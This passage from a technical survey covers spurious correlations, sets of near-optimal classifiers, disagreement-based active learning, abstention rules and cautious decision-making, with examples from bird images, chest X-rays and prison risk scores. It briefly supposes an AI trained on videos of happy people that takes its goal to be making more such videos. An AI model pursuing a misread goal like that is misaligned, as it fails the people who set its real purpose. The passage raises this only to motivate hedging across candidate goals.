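In Waterbirds, the pretrained network picked the rare images with mismatched backgrounds far more often than chance, and accuracy on mismatched images rose by 25 points. Networks without pretraining did not improve or got worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes features such as bird and background easier to separate linearly, and linear classifiers fitted to the networks' features supported this. This is encouraging for frozen features, although the main experiments updated the whole network.

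Choosing photographs to label by low confidence works well only when the concepts nearly cancel in the trained model's score. The best toy head gives mismatched photographs a score of zero, so this method would pick them immediately. But if the network encodes lettering twice as strongly as expression, the best head with a length of at most 5 gives a smiling face with SAD on it a score of −6.7. This score indicates near certainty, so the method wouldn't pick the photograph. The head $(5,0)$, which uses only expression, has a loss less than 0.01 higher and gives the same photograph a score of 5, so a search for disagreement within the Rashomon set would find the conflict.

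Later work uses that kind of disagreement to choose which examples to label. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) proposes a committee of only near-optimal models, because disagreement with poor models can be misleading when labels are noisy. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists every near-optimal decision tree of a certain simple kind and gives the more accurate trees more weight, partly because many of the trees do the same thing. Its committee did better than randomly varied ones, especially with moderate noise. Label noise is a different problem from a complete spurious correlation, where the labels can be clean.

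*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) is closer to the frozen-feature setting. It trains only a linear head on DINOv2 features and uses CLIP as a teacher, with both models frozen. Since the features never change, any improvement must come from the choice of examples. Project and Probe, which fits a head to a few target labels, could use the same kind of selection.

### Abstaining and acting cautiously

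When nobody is available to answer a query, a system can withhold a prediction. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five or ten networks, giving an answer only if all the networks in a group agreed. The answers were generally more accurate and more consistent between groups, but some images got no answer. On chest X-rays, some errors remained because every network made them.

Checking whether retrained copies agree unanimously is not much use for penalised linear heads, because the copies are nearly identical. A better rule is to abstain whenever the range of near-optimal scores includes zero. With both readers in the set and a mix rate of 10%, this leaves at most 90% of the photographs with an answer, which may be acceptable.

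The system has to abstain on rapidly more inputs as the set grows. In the toy example, with a tolerance of 0.01, every classifier in the set gives a positive score to a photograph of a smiling face with no word on it. At a tolerance of about 0.033, the set also includes a classifier that uses only the word. It gives this photograph a score of zero, so the system would have to abstain on it as well. Weakening the penalty has the same effect.

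One could instead fix the share of inputs that get an answer. *CHASE* (2026) describes a system for deciding from a sequence of measurements whether something is connected. It has a separate head for each hypothesis and a selector that abstains on some cases, with a threshold chosen so that the system answers 80% or 90% of them. The selector was trained on simulated data in which the ambiguous cases were marked, so abstention depended on more than the chance of an error. Those marks are unavailable when nobody has noticed the second concept. A fixed share can also be wrong for the data. If 30% of the target photographs are mismatched, a system that must answer 90% of all the photographs has to guess on at least 20% of them, however well it ranks them.

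Sometimes a system has to act, and Armstrong has suggested choosing actions that satisfy every candidate to some degree. His example is an AI trained on videos of happy people, which could conclude that its goal is to make people happy or to make more such videos. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure success at the two goals, it could maximise

$$\log R_1 + \log R_2.$$

If the budget is fixed and success is proportional to spending, it would spend half on each goal. Half the budget is wasted, but people still become happier. The logarithm also removes the need to put the two goals on a common scale, since doubling $R_1$ everywhere adds a constant and doesn't change the best action.

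This works less well with many candidates. If a thousand goals each need their own resources, the right one gets a thousandth of the budget. If nine of ten candidates are variations on making videos, videos get 90% of it. The result therefore depends on how one counts candidates, much as the Rashomon ratio depends on the chosen measure. Even an absurd candidate can rule out an action that leaves it with a value of zero.

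A stricter kind of caution is to judge each action by the lowest score that any candidate gives it. If a linear head scored actions instead of photographs, this score would drop as more of the action lay outside the span of the labelled examples. With a loose cap on the length of the weights, the system would reject almost any action that differs from its examples, including harmless improvements.

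Singh and Castillo tested a policy of this kind on real prison data. They gave each person the lowest risk score from any of their 78 models, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single scoring system, the policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders rated likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%. The share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17% to 31%, although the tool in use missed 84%.

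With a much larger set of models, almost everyone would get a low-risk rating from at least one model, and the policy would stop distinguishing between people. The policy also requires agreement about which mistake is worse. In the hospital programme, using the lowest estimate of each patient's need could deny care to the people who need it most. For the HAPPY/SAD photographs, neither answer is safer.
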